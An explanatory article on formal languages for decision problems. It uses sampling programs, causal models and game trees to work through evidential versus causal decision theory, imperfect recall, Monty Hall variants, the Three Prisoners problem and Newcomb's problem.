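# Formal frameworks for Newcomb-type and imperfect-recall decision problems

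## Decision problems, rival decision theories and imperfect recall

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. Rival decision theories agree about most choices but disagree about Newcomb-type problems, in which an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause. These problems are named after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In imperfect-recall problems, the agent forgets something it once knew or did, and may be unable to tell which of several situations it is in. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about both kinds of problem for decades, mostly by telling stories and consulting their intuitions about them. A formal framework replaces the story with an explicit description, such as a program or a diagram, from which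 anyone can calculate an answer and see which assumptions it depends on.

### A choice in numbers

A commuter has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her acts are the options open to her, taking it or leaving it. The states are the ways the world might be that matter to the result and that she does not control: here, rain or a dry day. An act and a state together fix an outcome, such as a walk through the rain with no umbrella. Utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome, and hers are these:

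| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by the corresponding credences. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should take it. If her credence in rain were below 0.25, she should leave it.

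New information changes credences by way of conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. Say the commuter has kept a record of a hundred mornings:

| Sky at breakfast | Umbrella | Mornings | Of these, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Taken | 30 | 18 |
| Dark | Left | 10 | 6 |
| Clear | Taken | 20 | 2 |
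| Clear | Left | 40 | 4 |

It rained on 30 of the 100 mornings, so P(rain) = 0.3. The sky was dark on 40 mornings, and rain followed on 24 of them, so P(rain | dark) = 24/40 = 0.6. Rain followed on 6 of the 60 clear mornings, so P(rain | clear) = 6/60 = 0.1.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The calculation above used the same credence in rain for both acts. In general, the probabilities may differ from act to act, and the two main theories disagree about which probabilities to use.

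Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on their being chosen. For an act a, with the sum running over all outcomes o and u(o) standing for the utility of o, the value is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o).

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected utility they would bring about:

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o).

The do(a) marks an intervention in which someone sets the act by hand, cutting its links to its usual causes and leaving the rest of the world's workings unchanged. Philosophers have also written CDT with counterfactual conditionals, such as "if I were to do this, that would happen". Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, write that EDT picks the act that we observe ourselves to have done in the best outcome, while CDT picks the act that causes the best outcome.

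The commuter's record is enough to show where the theories disagree, even if we ignore the sky and use only the totals. She took the umbrella on 50 mornings, and it rained on 20 of them. She left it on the other 50, and it rained on 10. So P(rain | take) = 0.4 and P(rain | leave) = 0.2. EDT therefore gives 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 for taking the umbrella and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 for leaving it. It ranks leaving first because rain was less frequent on the mornings she left the umbrella.

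An intervention would be a flatmate putting the umbrella in the agent's bag every morning without looking out of the window. The sky then no longer affects whether the agent carries it, but still affects the rain as before, so the probability of rain is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. The probability is the same if the flatmate instead hides the umbrella every morning. CDT therefore gives the original values, 7.4 for taking the umbrella and 7 for leaving it, and ranks taking it first.

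It is silly to leave an umbrella at home just to get good news about the weather, but a defender of EDT can easily reply that the commuter has seen the sky and should condition on that too. When the sky was dark, it rained on 18 of the 30 mornings she took the umbrella and on 6 of the 10 she left it, a rate of 0.6 in both cases. Once she has seen the sky, her act gives her no further evidence about rain. Both theories then recommend taking the umbrella under a dark sky (expected utility 6.8, against 4 for leaving it) and leaving it under a clear one (9, against 7.8 for taking it).

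Evidential and causal decision theory usually agree because, once the agent has taken account of what she already knows, an act is normally evidence only for what it causes, so P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal. In Newcomb-type problems, by stipulation, the act and the state remain correlated even after the agent has used everything she knows, and the act has no influence on the state. Evidential theorists treat this remaining correlation as evidence like any other, and hold that ignoring evidence needs a reason. Causal theorists reply that the state is the same whatever she does now, so the correlation gives her no reason to prefer one act to the other.

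EDT's formula is undefined for any act a that the agent is certain she will not perform, because P(o | a) has P(a) as its denominator and P(a) is then zero. An intervention can still set such an act, provided the problem description specifies what would follow from it.

### Forgetting, and how a game tree records it

Game theorists use a tree to describe an agent who forgets. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. Play starts at the root and moves along branches labelled with actions. At each point before the end, the action is chosen either by a player or by chance, with fixed probabilities. Each end point has a utility for each player. A player's decision points are grouped into information sets, and when she is at a point in one of these sets, she cannot tell it apart from the others in that set. All the points in a set must offer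 the same actions, since otherwise she could use the available actions to work out where she was. She always knows the shape of the whole tree but may not know her own position in it.

Here is a small tree with one player and three decision points, which fits a payoff formula that Tewolde and colleagues use as an example:

```
point 1 --continue--> point 2 --continue--> point 3 --continue--> 0
   |                     |                     |
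  exit                  exit                  exit
   |                     |                     |
   0                     0                     6
```

The player earns a payoff only by continuing twice and then exiting. If each point is its own information set, she always knows where she is and collects 6 by following that plan.

Now put all three points into a single information set. She arrives at point 2 or 3 with no idea whether she has been in this situation before. This is absent-mindedness, the form of imperfect recall in which one play of the game can pass through the same information set twice or more. She can no longer plan to continue twice and then exit, because a policy (a rule that assigns an act, or odds over acts, to each thing the agent might observe) has only one thing to respond to. Her whole policy is one number c, the probability of continuing, and her expected utility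 is the chance of continuing, continuing again and then exiting, times 6:

6 · c · c · (1 − c).

"Always continue" and "always exit" both earn nothing, while tossing a fair coin at each point earns 0.75. The slope of the formula, 6(2c − 3c²), is zero at c = 2/3, where expected utility reaches its maximum of 8/9, or about 0.89. That policy is ex ante optimal, meaning it is the best of all policies when judged before the problem begins. The formula squares c because the absent-minded player makes the same choice twice without knowing it.

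A player's experience at a decision point consists of the information sets she passed through on the way there and the actions she took in them. A game has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. The merged tree fails this test because points 1 and 2 share an information set, but the player's experience is empty at point 1 and includes one "continue" at point 2.

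A player can have imperfect recall without being absent-minded. Tewolde and colleagues adapt an example in which a forgetful footballer takes a penalty. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice, and she can shoot to a side only if she picked it both times. No play of the game visits the same information set twice, so she is not absent-minded. But her recall is imperfect, because her second information set contains a point that follows "left" and a point that follows "right", and her experiences leading to those points differ. The goalkeeper does not know which way she will shoot, but he has forgotten nothing, so he has imperfect information with perfect recall.

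The footballer example shows why it matters how an agent randomises. She could toss a coin at each decision point, or toss one coin at the outset and follow a complete plan, left-left or right-right. The two methods are equivalent with perfect recall, but here separate coins disagree half the time and spoil the shot. Tewolde and colleagues allow only separate coins, on the ground that sticking to a plan drawn at the outset would introduce a form of memory. Under this restriction, the penalty game has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). In the three-point tree, by contrast, separate coins do better. The only complete plans are "always continue" and "always exit", both worth nothing, so choosing between them with a single coin is also worth nothing. The player can reach 8/9 only by randomising afresh at each point.

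Imperfect recall can also describe situations other than human forgetting. Tewolde and colleagues list several, including a team whose members cannot communicate, copies of one agent that cannot see each other's choices, and an AI system that developers test in simulation and that must later act without knowing what it did there. EDT and CDT diverge again in such cases, because an agent at one point of an information set has to decide what its choice there indicates, or brings about, at the other points. Tewolde and colleagues therefore define two kinds of equilibrium among the "selves" of a single player, one evidential and one causal. Every ex ante optimal policy satisfies both, but a policy that satisfies one of them need not be optimal.

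### How far philosophers disagree

In the most recent large survey of professional opinion, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world a hundred questions, including one on Newcomb's problem and one on Sleeping Beauty. In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box or two after a reliable predictor has filled them based on its forecast of that choice. In Sleeping Beauty, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, wiping her memory between wakings, and ask for her credence in heads. Those who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers.

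The percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it, and exclude those who skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with it.

| Question | Answers counted | Share for each answer | Other | Skipped or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,071 | One box 31.19%, two boxes 39.03% | 30.81% | 714 |
| Sleeping Beauty | 429 | One-third 27.74%, one-half 18.65% | 53.61% | 702 |

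(The Newcomb row adds up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.)

Two boxes and one-third are the leading answers, but neither reaches 40%. Among those who took a side, about 56% favor two boxes and about 60% favor one-third. The Sleeping Beauty figures deserve less weight. More than three in five of the philosophers who faced that question skipped it, so the 429 who answered probably have some interest in the puzzle, and over half of them chose neither standard answer. The survey also did not record reasons. A philosopher may take one box without accepting EDT, so the Newcomb row is at best a rough guide to support for the two theories.

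### Three ways to write a problem down

Some of this disagreement may come from people solving different problems under one name. In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) blame the ambiguity of natural language, which lets readers of the same story make different unstated assumptions, and the lack of a widely accepted formal language for stating them. They hope that "proper formalisation dispels confusion", which seems right where confusion is the cause. But the commuter's record included the frequency of every event, and the two theories still ranked her acts differently when the sky was left out, so a complete description of a problem need not end disagreement about what to do.

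According to Di Lavore and Román, a usable formal language has to express chance processes and constraints on them, and make the implicit assumptions of a decision theory explicit. Three kinds of description are candidates. A sampling program is a short list of instructions that draw values at random (the sky, then the weather and the act given the sky). It can also include an OBSERVE statement, which deletes every possibility in which a stated condition fails. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability rule for each variable. An intervention removes the arrows that lead into the variable it sets. A game tree lays out the moves of chance and of the players in order, and its information sets group the positions a player cannot tell apart. All three can describe the umbrella case. Harder cases do not fit all three as easily, because an intervention requires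 knowing which way the arrows run, and a model of a forgetful agent needs something that serves as an information set.

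## Monty Hall and the language of sampling and conditioning

A contestant on a game show faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. She picks the middle door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens the left door to show her a goat and offers to let her switch to the right door. Steve Selvin published this puzzle, the Monty Hall problem, in 1975. It became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant told readers of her magazine column that the contestant should switch. Thousands of letters followed, and according to *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008), many professional mathematicians insisted that she was wrong.

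Because almost everyone now accepts her answer, the puzzle is a good way to learn the sampling language of Di Lavore and colleagues. Nobody disputes what the contestant wants or which decision theory she should follow, so two careful people who get different answers must have described the show differently.

### The program, line by line

The language has three kinds of line. A sampling statement, written x ← d, draws a value for the variable x from the distribution d, which may depend on variables drawn earlier. An OBSERVE statement imposes a condition. A RETURN statement ends the program and lists the variables we want to know about. With L, M and R for the three doors, the game show becomes:

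```
1  car  ← uniform{L, M, R}
2  host ← case car of
             L ↦ R
             M ↦ L or R, probability 1/2 each
             R ↦ L
3  OBSERVE(host = L)
4  RETURN(car)
```

| After line | Possibilities left | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 L + 1/3 M + 1/3 R | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 (L, R) + 1/6 (M, L) + 1/6 (M, R) + 1/3 (R, L) | 1 |
| 3 | 1/6 (M, L) + 1/3 (R, L) | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/6 M + 1/3 R | 1/2 |

Each term is a probability followed by the values of the variables, in the order the program introduced them. So 1/6 (M, L) means a probability of 1/6 that the car is in the middle and the host opens the left door. To run a sampling line, we divide each term's probability among the possible results. The M term splits in two at line 2 because the host has a choice of two doors. The other two terms each keep their 1/3 because the host may not open the contestant's door or the car's, which leaves him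 one door.

To run an OBSERVE line, we cross out the terms that break the condition and leave the others as they are. What remains is a subdistribution, an assignment of probabilities that add up to at most 1, and the missing part is what OBSERVE has deleted. The total that remains is the validity, here 1/2. Dividing each term by the validity, a step called rescaling, gives the posterior: 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the right one. The contestant doubles her chances by switching. (If an OBSERVE line deletes everything, the validity is zero and there is no posterior, which causes trouble in puzzles where the agent has already seen what is in a box.)

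The validity is the probability that events would have matched the observations, and two programs can have the same posterior but different validities. Di Lavore and Román's *Solving Puzzles in Decision Theory*, an earlier draft of this work, gives a medical example. One person in twenty has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. Someone tests positive twice and then negative. The validity is 381/4000, about 0.095, and the posterior probability of illness is 27/635, or about 4.3% (the draft misprints the denominator as 625). If we learn only that two of the three tests were positive, and not in which order, the validity triples but the posterior stays the same.

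### When the host slips

In the Monty Fall problem, which Rosenthal devised, the host loses his footing on a banana peel and by accident knocks open a door that the contestant did not pick, "which just happens not to contain the car". Di Lavore and colleagues write this without any host at all:

```
1  car ← uniform{L, M, R}      1/3 L + 1/3 M + 1/3 R
2  OBSERVE(car ≠ L)            1/3 M + 1/3 R
3  RETURN(car)                 1/3 M + 1/3 R
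```

The validity is 2/3 and the posterior is 1/2 for each closed door, so switching gains nothing. The program leaves out the host's accident, but including it does not change the posterior. Suppose the host falls against the left or the right door with equal probability, wherever the car is. There are then six possibilities, each with probability 1/6. Observing that he opened the left door and that the car was not there leaves 1/6 for the middle door and 1/6 for the right. The validity drops to 1/3, and the posterior is still 1/2 for each closed door. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, reach the same result for a host who picks one of the two other doors at random, a version they call Random Monty.

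Pynes (2013), in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, objects that Rosenthal misread his own story. On Pynes's reading, the fall as described never reveals the car, so Monty Fall is equivalent to the Monty Hall problem and switching wins with probability 2/3. He gets even odds only for a rewritten version, Monty Fall*, in which the fall could have revealed the car and we exclude the cases where it did.

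The programs show where Pynes and Rosenthal disagree. "No car behind the open door" can be a rule of the process, written into the line that draws the host's door, or something that turned out to be true this time, written as an OBSERVE line. Pynes reads the phrase about the car as a rule, and Rosenthal reads it as an observation. Rosenthal seems to have the better reading of the English, since "just happens" sounds much more like an observation. But no calculation could have shown that, because both programs are correct as programs.

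### A host with a favourite door

The Monty Hall program contains another assumption that is easy to miss. When the car is behind the contestant's door, the host picks between the other two with equal probability. Suppose instead that he opens the left door with probability p whenever he has a choice. The M case of line 2 becomes "L with probability p, R with probability 1 − p", and the possibilities after that line are

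1/3 (L, R) + p/3 (M, L) + (1 − p)/3 (M, R) + 1/3 (R, L).

Observing that the host opened the left door leaves p/3 for the middle and 1/3 for the right, so the validity is (1 + p)/3. After rescaling, the car is behind the right door with probability

(1/3) ÷ ((1 + p)/3) = 1/(1 + p).

If he opens the right door instead, the same steps with 1 − p in place of p give 1/(2 − p). Rosenthal derives both formulas for a problem he calls Monty Small.

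| p | Chance that he opens the left door | Switching then wins | Switching wins if he opens the right door | Always switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 5/12 | 4/5 | 4/7 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

If p = 0, the host opens the left door only when he has no alternative, so when he opens it, the contestant knows that the car is behind the door on the right. If p = 1, he opens the left door whenever he may, so when he opens it, the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door.

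The last column is the same in every row because a contestant who resolves in advance to switch whatever happens wins exactly when her first pick was wrong, regardless of the host's habits. This settles a second disagreement between Rosenthal and Pynes. Rosenthal calls the host's even-handedness a crucial assumption, while Pynes holds that it explains nothing. The assumption is crucial to the contestant's credence once she has seen which door opened, but it doesn't affect how often a policy of switching wins.

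The value of p is also irrelevant to whether the contestant should switch; she needs it only to calculate her exact chance of winning by switching. Gill, in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010), points out that the question in vos Savant's column is about what to do, not about a probability. The chance of winning by switching, 1/(1 + p), is never below 1/2, so a contestant who knows nothing about the host's habits can switch without lowering her chances.

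A popular shortcut leaves all this out. Her door had a 1/3 chance at the start, the argument goes, and she knew the host would show her a goat behind another door, so her door still has a 1/3 chance. Every step also applies to the host with p = 1, where the correct figure is 1/2. Fallis and Lewis list more than two dozen works that rely on this shortcut or a close relative, including a 2009 piece by Rosenthal, who had dismissed the argument as "shaky" the year before. The starting odds matter too. If the car is on the left with probability 1/2, in the middle with probability 1/3 and on the right with probability 1/6, an even-handed host who opens the left door leaves a weight of 1/6 on each of the others, so switching no longer helps.

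### Observation protocols

In all these versions the contestant sees the same thing, a goat behind the left door. The versions differ in their observation protocol, the process by which a piece of information came to be observed.

| How the left door came to be open | Switching wins |
|---|---|
| The host opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 0 |
| He opens one of the other doors at random and finds a goat | 1/2 |
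| He always shows a goat, and picks at random if he can | 2/3 |
| He always shows a goat, and avoids the left door if he can | 1 |

Fallis and Lewis call the host in the top row Mean Monty. In a program, the line that models him returns "no door" when the car is behind the left or right door, so OBSERVE(host = L) leaves only the case where the car is behind the middle door.

The natural mistake is to cross out the left door, note that the two remaining doors began equal and conclude that they are still equal. This is the calculation in the Monty Fall program. Di Lavore and colleagues credit Rosenthal with the charitable suggestion that people who distrusted vos Savant's answer may have been thinking of Monty Fall. Fallis and Lewis quote vos Savant's own impression that nearly all her critics understood the intended scenario. If she was right, most of them erred only in the calculation. A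 formal language might still have helped, because it is hard to write the line for the host's choice without noticing that he opens the left door twice as often when the car is on the right as when it is in the middle.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2014), describe the mistake as conditioning in a "naive space", which for Monty Hall has three members, one for each position of the car. The "sophisticated space" also records what the host would have done in each case, and conditioning there gives the right answer. They use a criterion from statistics, "coarsening at random", to say when the naive method is safe: the observation must have been equally likely under every possibility consistent with it. Random Monty meets this criterion because he opens the left door half the time whether the car is in the middle or on the right.

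*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone secretly rolls a die and announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", choosing at random when both are true. After the announcement "1 to 4", the correct probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because a roll of 1 or 2 was certain to produce that announcement and a roll of 3 or 4 had only an even chance of doing so. The naive method gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. No rule for choosing the announcement would make this method right for both announcements, because a roll of 3 would have to produce each of them with certainty.

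This solution requires knowing the protocol. *Updating Probabilities* warns that the sophisticated space is often unclear, and that the need for one may become apparent only after the fact. In the Judy Benjamin puzzle, a soldier receives a message from headquarters, and a full model would have to cover everything headquarters might have said and when it would have said it. A sampling program needs the same information, and writing one shows which line is missing but not what it should contain.

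### Rearranging a program

The language has an interchange axiom, which lets two neighbouring lines swap places if neither uses a variable that the other introduces. In a fuller version of Monty Hall, the contestant's pick is also a random draw, player ← uniform{L, M, R}. The lines for the car and the player may come in either order, but the host's line has to come after both because his choice depends on them. So the order of the lines doesn't show which event happened first, except where one line depends on another.

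We can rescale at the end or after every line, and Di Lavore and colleagues prove that the final posterior is the same. In the fuller program, OBSERVE(player = M) leaves a total of 1/3, and OBSERVE(host = L) then leaves 1/18 for the middle door and 1/9 for the right. Rescaling at the end gives 1/3 and 2/3. If we rescale after the first OBSERVE, the second leaves 1/6 and 1/3 instead, which also rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. Rescaling after every line loses only the overall validity of 1/6, unless we keep the totals we divide by and multiply them.

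The theorem does not allow rescaling each case separately before combining them. The host's line and the observation after it keep half the probability of the middle door and all the probability of the right door. If we rescale the two cases separately, each becomes a certainty, so the difference between them disappears and each door gets probability 1/2, which is the same mistake the letter-writers made.

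Di Lavore and colleagues also prove that their rules are sound and complete for copy-discard-compare categories, which are mathematical settings where one can copy a value, discard it, or check whether two values are equal. Soundness means that if the rules prove two programs equal, the programs have the same result in every such setting. Completeness means that if two programs have the same result in every such setting, the rules can prove them equal. Subdistributions are one of these settings, so the rules never lead to a wrong probability. The rules are not complete for subdistributions alone, because some equalities depend on arithmetic. For example, a calculation shows that tossing a fair coin and then turning it over gives the same distribution as just tossing it, but the rules for rearranging lines cannot prove this. Adding rules for mixing probabilities would make the system complete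 for subdistributions, but it would then exclude other settings such as continuous probability.

The notation comes from the programming language Haskell, whose "arrow notation" chains computations together in the same line-by-line style. Di Lavore and colleagues simplify it and add OBSERVE. The mathematics comes from the partial Markov categories of Di Lavore and Román. Ordinary Markov categories describe random processes with diagrams, and partial ones also allow a process to fail, which makes it possible to impose a constraint afterwards. In both notations, using one variable twice reuses a single coin toss, whereas writing the sampling line twice makes two tosses, a distinction that matters for forgetful agents.

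### Choices as random draws

The Monty Hall program does not represent the contestant's decision. It returns a posterior, which we use to decide for her. The language has no "choose" statement, so an act can appear in a program only as a sampled variable, such as choice ← uniform{stick, switch}. To evaluate switching, we add OBSERVE(choice = switch) and compute the expected utility, then do the same for sticking. The probabilities in the sampling line are arbitrary, but they don't affect the result as long as they are nonzero, because OBSERVE removes the other act and rescaling cancels the probability of the observed one.

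The language also has no intervention operator. With the commuter's record from the previous section and no information about the sky, OBSERVE(umbrella = taken) gives a 0.4 probability of rain, the figure that EDT uses. Adding a line to the program cannot produce CDT's 0.3, which requires a different program where the umbrella no longer depends on the sky.

Other languages have a separate construct for decisions. DTProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, marks a decision with a question mark in place of a probability, and its solver looks for the combination of decisions with the highest expected utility. In KU Leuven's tutorial example *Umbrella*, rain has probability 0.3 and wind 0.5, and an umbrella breaks if both occur. Staying dry has utility 60, a broken umbrella −40, carrying a raincoat −20 and carrying an umbrella −2. The solver selects the umbrella without the raincoat,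 with an expected utility of 43. Calculating the alternatives by hand gives 42 for taking neither, 40 for the raincoat alone and 32 for both. In the language of Di Lavore and colleagues, each of the four options would need a separate run, and the results would be compared outside the program.

### A program that mistranslates its story

The Three Prisoners problem is older than Monty Hall and has the same structure. Prisoners A, B and C are on death row, and the governor pardons one of them at random. The warden knows which one, but may not tell any prisoner his own fate. A asks the warden to name one of B and C who will be executed, and the warden, who does not lie, names B. A may think his chance of a pardon has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

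Di Lavore and Román formalised this in their draft, and the later paper by Di Lavore and colleagues formalises it again. The two programs differ only in the line for the warden's answer:

| | Draft | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| If A has the pardon, the warden names | B or C, 1/2 each | B or C, 1/2 each |
| If B has it | B | C |
| If C has it | C | B |
| Left after observing the answer "B" | 1/6 A + 1/3 B | 1/6 A + 1/3 C |
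| Validity | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Posterior for the pardon | 1/3 A, 2/3 B | 1/3 A, 2/3 C |

In the draft, A asks the warden who will be executed, but the warden names the pardoned man whenever that man is B or C. The prisoner he says will be executed is therefore probably the one who was pardoned. The later paper corrects the line containing this error, so that when the warden names B, A's chance of a pardon stays at 1/3 and C's rises to 2/3.

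The arithmetic in the draft's table is right, and every line is legal. The error is also easy to overlook because the puzzle is about A, whose chance is 1/3 in both versions.

One way to catch such an error is to add an OBSERVE line that the story makes redundant. If the warden is honest and has said that B will die, then OBSERVE(pardon ≠ B) should delete nothing. This holds in the later paper's program, but in the draft's program the line deletes 1/3 from the remaining probability of 1/2, and A's pardon becomes certain.

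## Newcomb's problem written as a sampling program

A sampling program for Newcomb's problem has to sample the choice as well as the prize, because someone has filled the boxes according to what he expects the chooser to do. In the Monty Hall problem, by contrast, the contestant's preference among doors doesn't affect where the car is. Nozick retold Newcomb's problem for a wide readership in 1974, in a reply to letters from *Scientific American* readers that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

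A Being has correctly predicted your choices in many other situations, and many other people's choices in this one. You face two boxes, the first containing $1,000 and the second containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. If the Being predicted that you would take only the second, he put the million in it. If he predicted that you would take both or let a random event decide, he left it empty. By the time you choose, he has already acted. You know all this, and he knows that you know it. Nozick suggests imagining the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to test a theory of human psychology.

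### Two arguments from the same four sums

The expected-utility argument starts from the Being's reliability:

| | The Being is right | The Being is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act you choose, taking only the second box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so you should take only the second box.

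The dominance argument starts from what is already in the second box:

| | The million is there | The box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

One act dominates another if it does better in every state. Here the top row beats the bottom row by $1,000 in both columns, and nothing you do now can change which column you are in. So you should take both boxes. Nozick adds that it seems to make no difference if the second box is transparent on its far side and somebody has been staring into it for a week.

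The two tables contain the same four sums, but only the second has a dominant row. Many of Gardner's correspondents concluded that the second table is illegitimate, because they held that dominance reasoning is sound only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Whether the million is there is not independent of what you do, though whether the Being is right may be. Nozick had stated this rule in his 1969 essay and then rejected it, for a reason that affects how to write the program.

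Of the first 148 letters from the magazine's readers, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist. The philosophers in the 2020 survey, by contrast, leaned towards two boxes.

### Accuracy as an OBSERVE line

Di Lavore and colleagues reduce the prizes to $1 in the first box and either $10 or nothing in the second. In the program below, "one" means taking only the second box and "both" means taking both boxes.

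```
1  prediction ← uniform{one, both}
2  choice     ← uniform{one, both}
3  OBSERVE(prediction = choice)
4  outcome    ← case (prediction, choice) of
                  (one, one)   ↦ $10
                  (one, both)  ↦ $11
                  (both, one)  ↦ $0
                  (both, both) ↦ $1
5  OBSERVE(choice = one)    or    OBSERVE(choice = both)
6  RETURN(outcome)
```

| After line | Possibilities left, as (prediction, choice) | Total |
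|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 one + 1/2 both | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 (one, one) + 1/4 (one, both) + 1/4 (both, one) + 1/4 (both, both) | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 (one, one) + 1/4 (both, both) | 1/2 |
| 5, observing "one" | 1/4 (one, one), paying $10 | 1/4 |
| 5, observing "both" | 1/4 (both, both), paying $1 | 1/4 |

After rescaling, one box yields $10 for certain and two boxes yield $1.

Up to line 2, the prediction and the choice are as unrelated as two coin tosses, and the Being would be right half the time. Line 3 makes him accurate by deleting every case in which he was wrong, which are the cases that pay $11 and $0. The dominance argument compares $11 with $10 and $1 with $0, so line 3 removes one of the two payoffs from each comparison.

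The decision theory enters at line 5, which conditions on the act as EDT does. Di Lavore and Román say so in their earlier draft. The 2024 paper takes the same step without naming the theory. The paper also calls it "generally accepted" that a formalisation which ignores statistical correlations gets the wrong answer, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the survey.

### An 80% predictor and the break-even point

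For a fallible Being, Di Lavore and colleagues replace line 3 with two lines:

```
3a  correctness ← case (prediction, choice) of
                    equal     ↦ true with 4/5, false with 1/5
                    different ↦ true with 1/5, false with 4/5
3b  OBSERVE(correctness = true)
```

This leaves 1/5 (one, one) + 1/20 (one, both) + 1/20 (both, one) + 1/5 (both, both). Among the cases in which you take one box, the second box is full four times in five, so one box is worth 4/5 × $10 + 1/5 × $0 = $8. Among the cases in which you take both, it is full one time in five, so two boxes are worth 1/5 × $11 + 4/5 × $1 = $3. (The paper's prose attaches the one-box label to the $3, but its program has the two the right way round.)

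How accurate does the Being have to be before one box comes out ahead? Suppose that, whichever act you choose, he has foreseen it with probability a. One box is then worth 10a, and two boxes are worth a + 11(1 − a) = 11 − 10a. These are equal when 20a = 11, so the break-even accuracy is 55%. With a small prize s and a large prize L, the same steps give

a = (L + s) / 2L = 1/2 + s/2L.

With Nozick's payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxers average more than two-boxers if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, a threshold that many of Gardner's correspondents also calculated. It is barely above chance because the extra $1,000 is small compared with the $1,000,000.

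Nozick points out that the figure assumes utility proportional to money. If utility grows as the square root of the sum, the break-even accuracy rises to about 61% for the small prizes and 50.8% for Nozick's. One of the correspondents, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that people disagree about the problem only because they value money differently. Nozick answers that people who choose differently here may still make the same choices among ordinary gambles. The dominance argument doesn't depend on the shape of the utility curve, as long as more money is better.

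### The prior behind the noisy line

Line 1 of the program is an assumption, since nothing in the story implies that the Being predicts one-boxing half the time. The draft does mark its uniform draws as assumed. Let q be the probability that line 1 assigns to a one-box prediction.

With the perfect predictor, q hardly matters. Only one case survives for each act, and rescaling gives that case probability 1 whatever its nonzero weight was. If q is 0, no one-boxing case survives, so one-boxing has no posterior. The probability in line 2 doesn't matter either, since line 5 fixes the choice.

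With the 80% predictor, q can reverse the verdict. Imagine 2,000 runs in which half the choosers take one box and q is 0.01:

| Prediction | Choice | Runs drawn | Runs kept by line 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 10 | 8 |
| One | Both | 10 | 2 |
| Both | One | 990 | 198 |
| Both | Both | 990 | 792 |

The Being was right in 800 of the 1,000 runs kept, so he is still 80% accurate, but choosers who took both boxes now do better on average than those who took one. Of the 206 who took one box, 8 found $10 in it, for an average of about $0.39. Of the 794 who took both, 2 found the $10, for an average of about $1.03 including the sure dollar.

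In general, the noisy line gives a one-boxer a full box with probability

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)),

and a two-boxer with probability 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)).

| q | Full box, given one | Full box, given both | One box is worth | Two boxes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 0.3% | $0.39 | $1.03 |
| 0.1 | 30.8% | 2.7% | $3.08 | $1.27 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.9 | 97.3% | 69.2% | $9.73 | $7.92 |
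| 0.99 | 99.7% | 96.1% | $9.97 | $10.61 |

Taking one box is better when q is between about 2.9% and 97.1%, and taking both is better outside that range. At either extreme, the Being's general expectation is so strong that learning your choice barely changes the odds on the second box, and the sure dollar is worth more than that shift in odds. With Nozick's sums, the same reversal requires a much more extreme prior. At 80% accuracy, taking both boxes is better at the low end only when q is below about 0.027%.

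The name "correctness" is misleading. When the prediction and the choice differ, the prediction is wrong, yet line 3a still makes "correctness" true in a fifth of those cases. The variable is like the result of a test that checks whether the two match and errs one time in five. If we keep only the runs where it is true, the result depends on how often the two matched before filtering, just as the share of patients with a positive test who are ill depends on how common the illness is.

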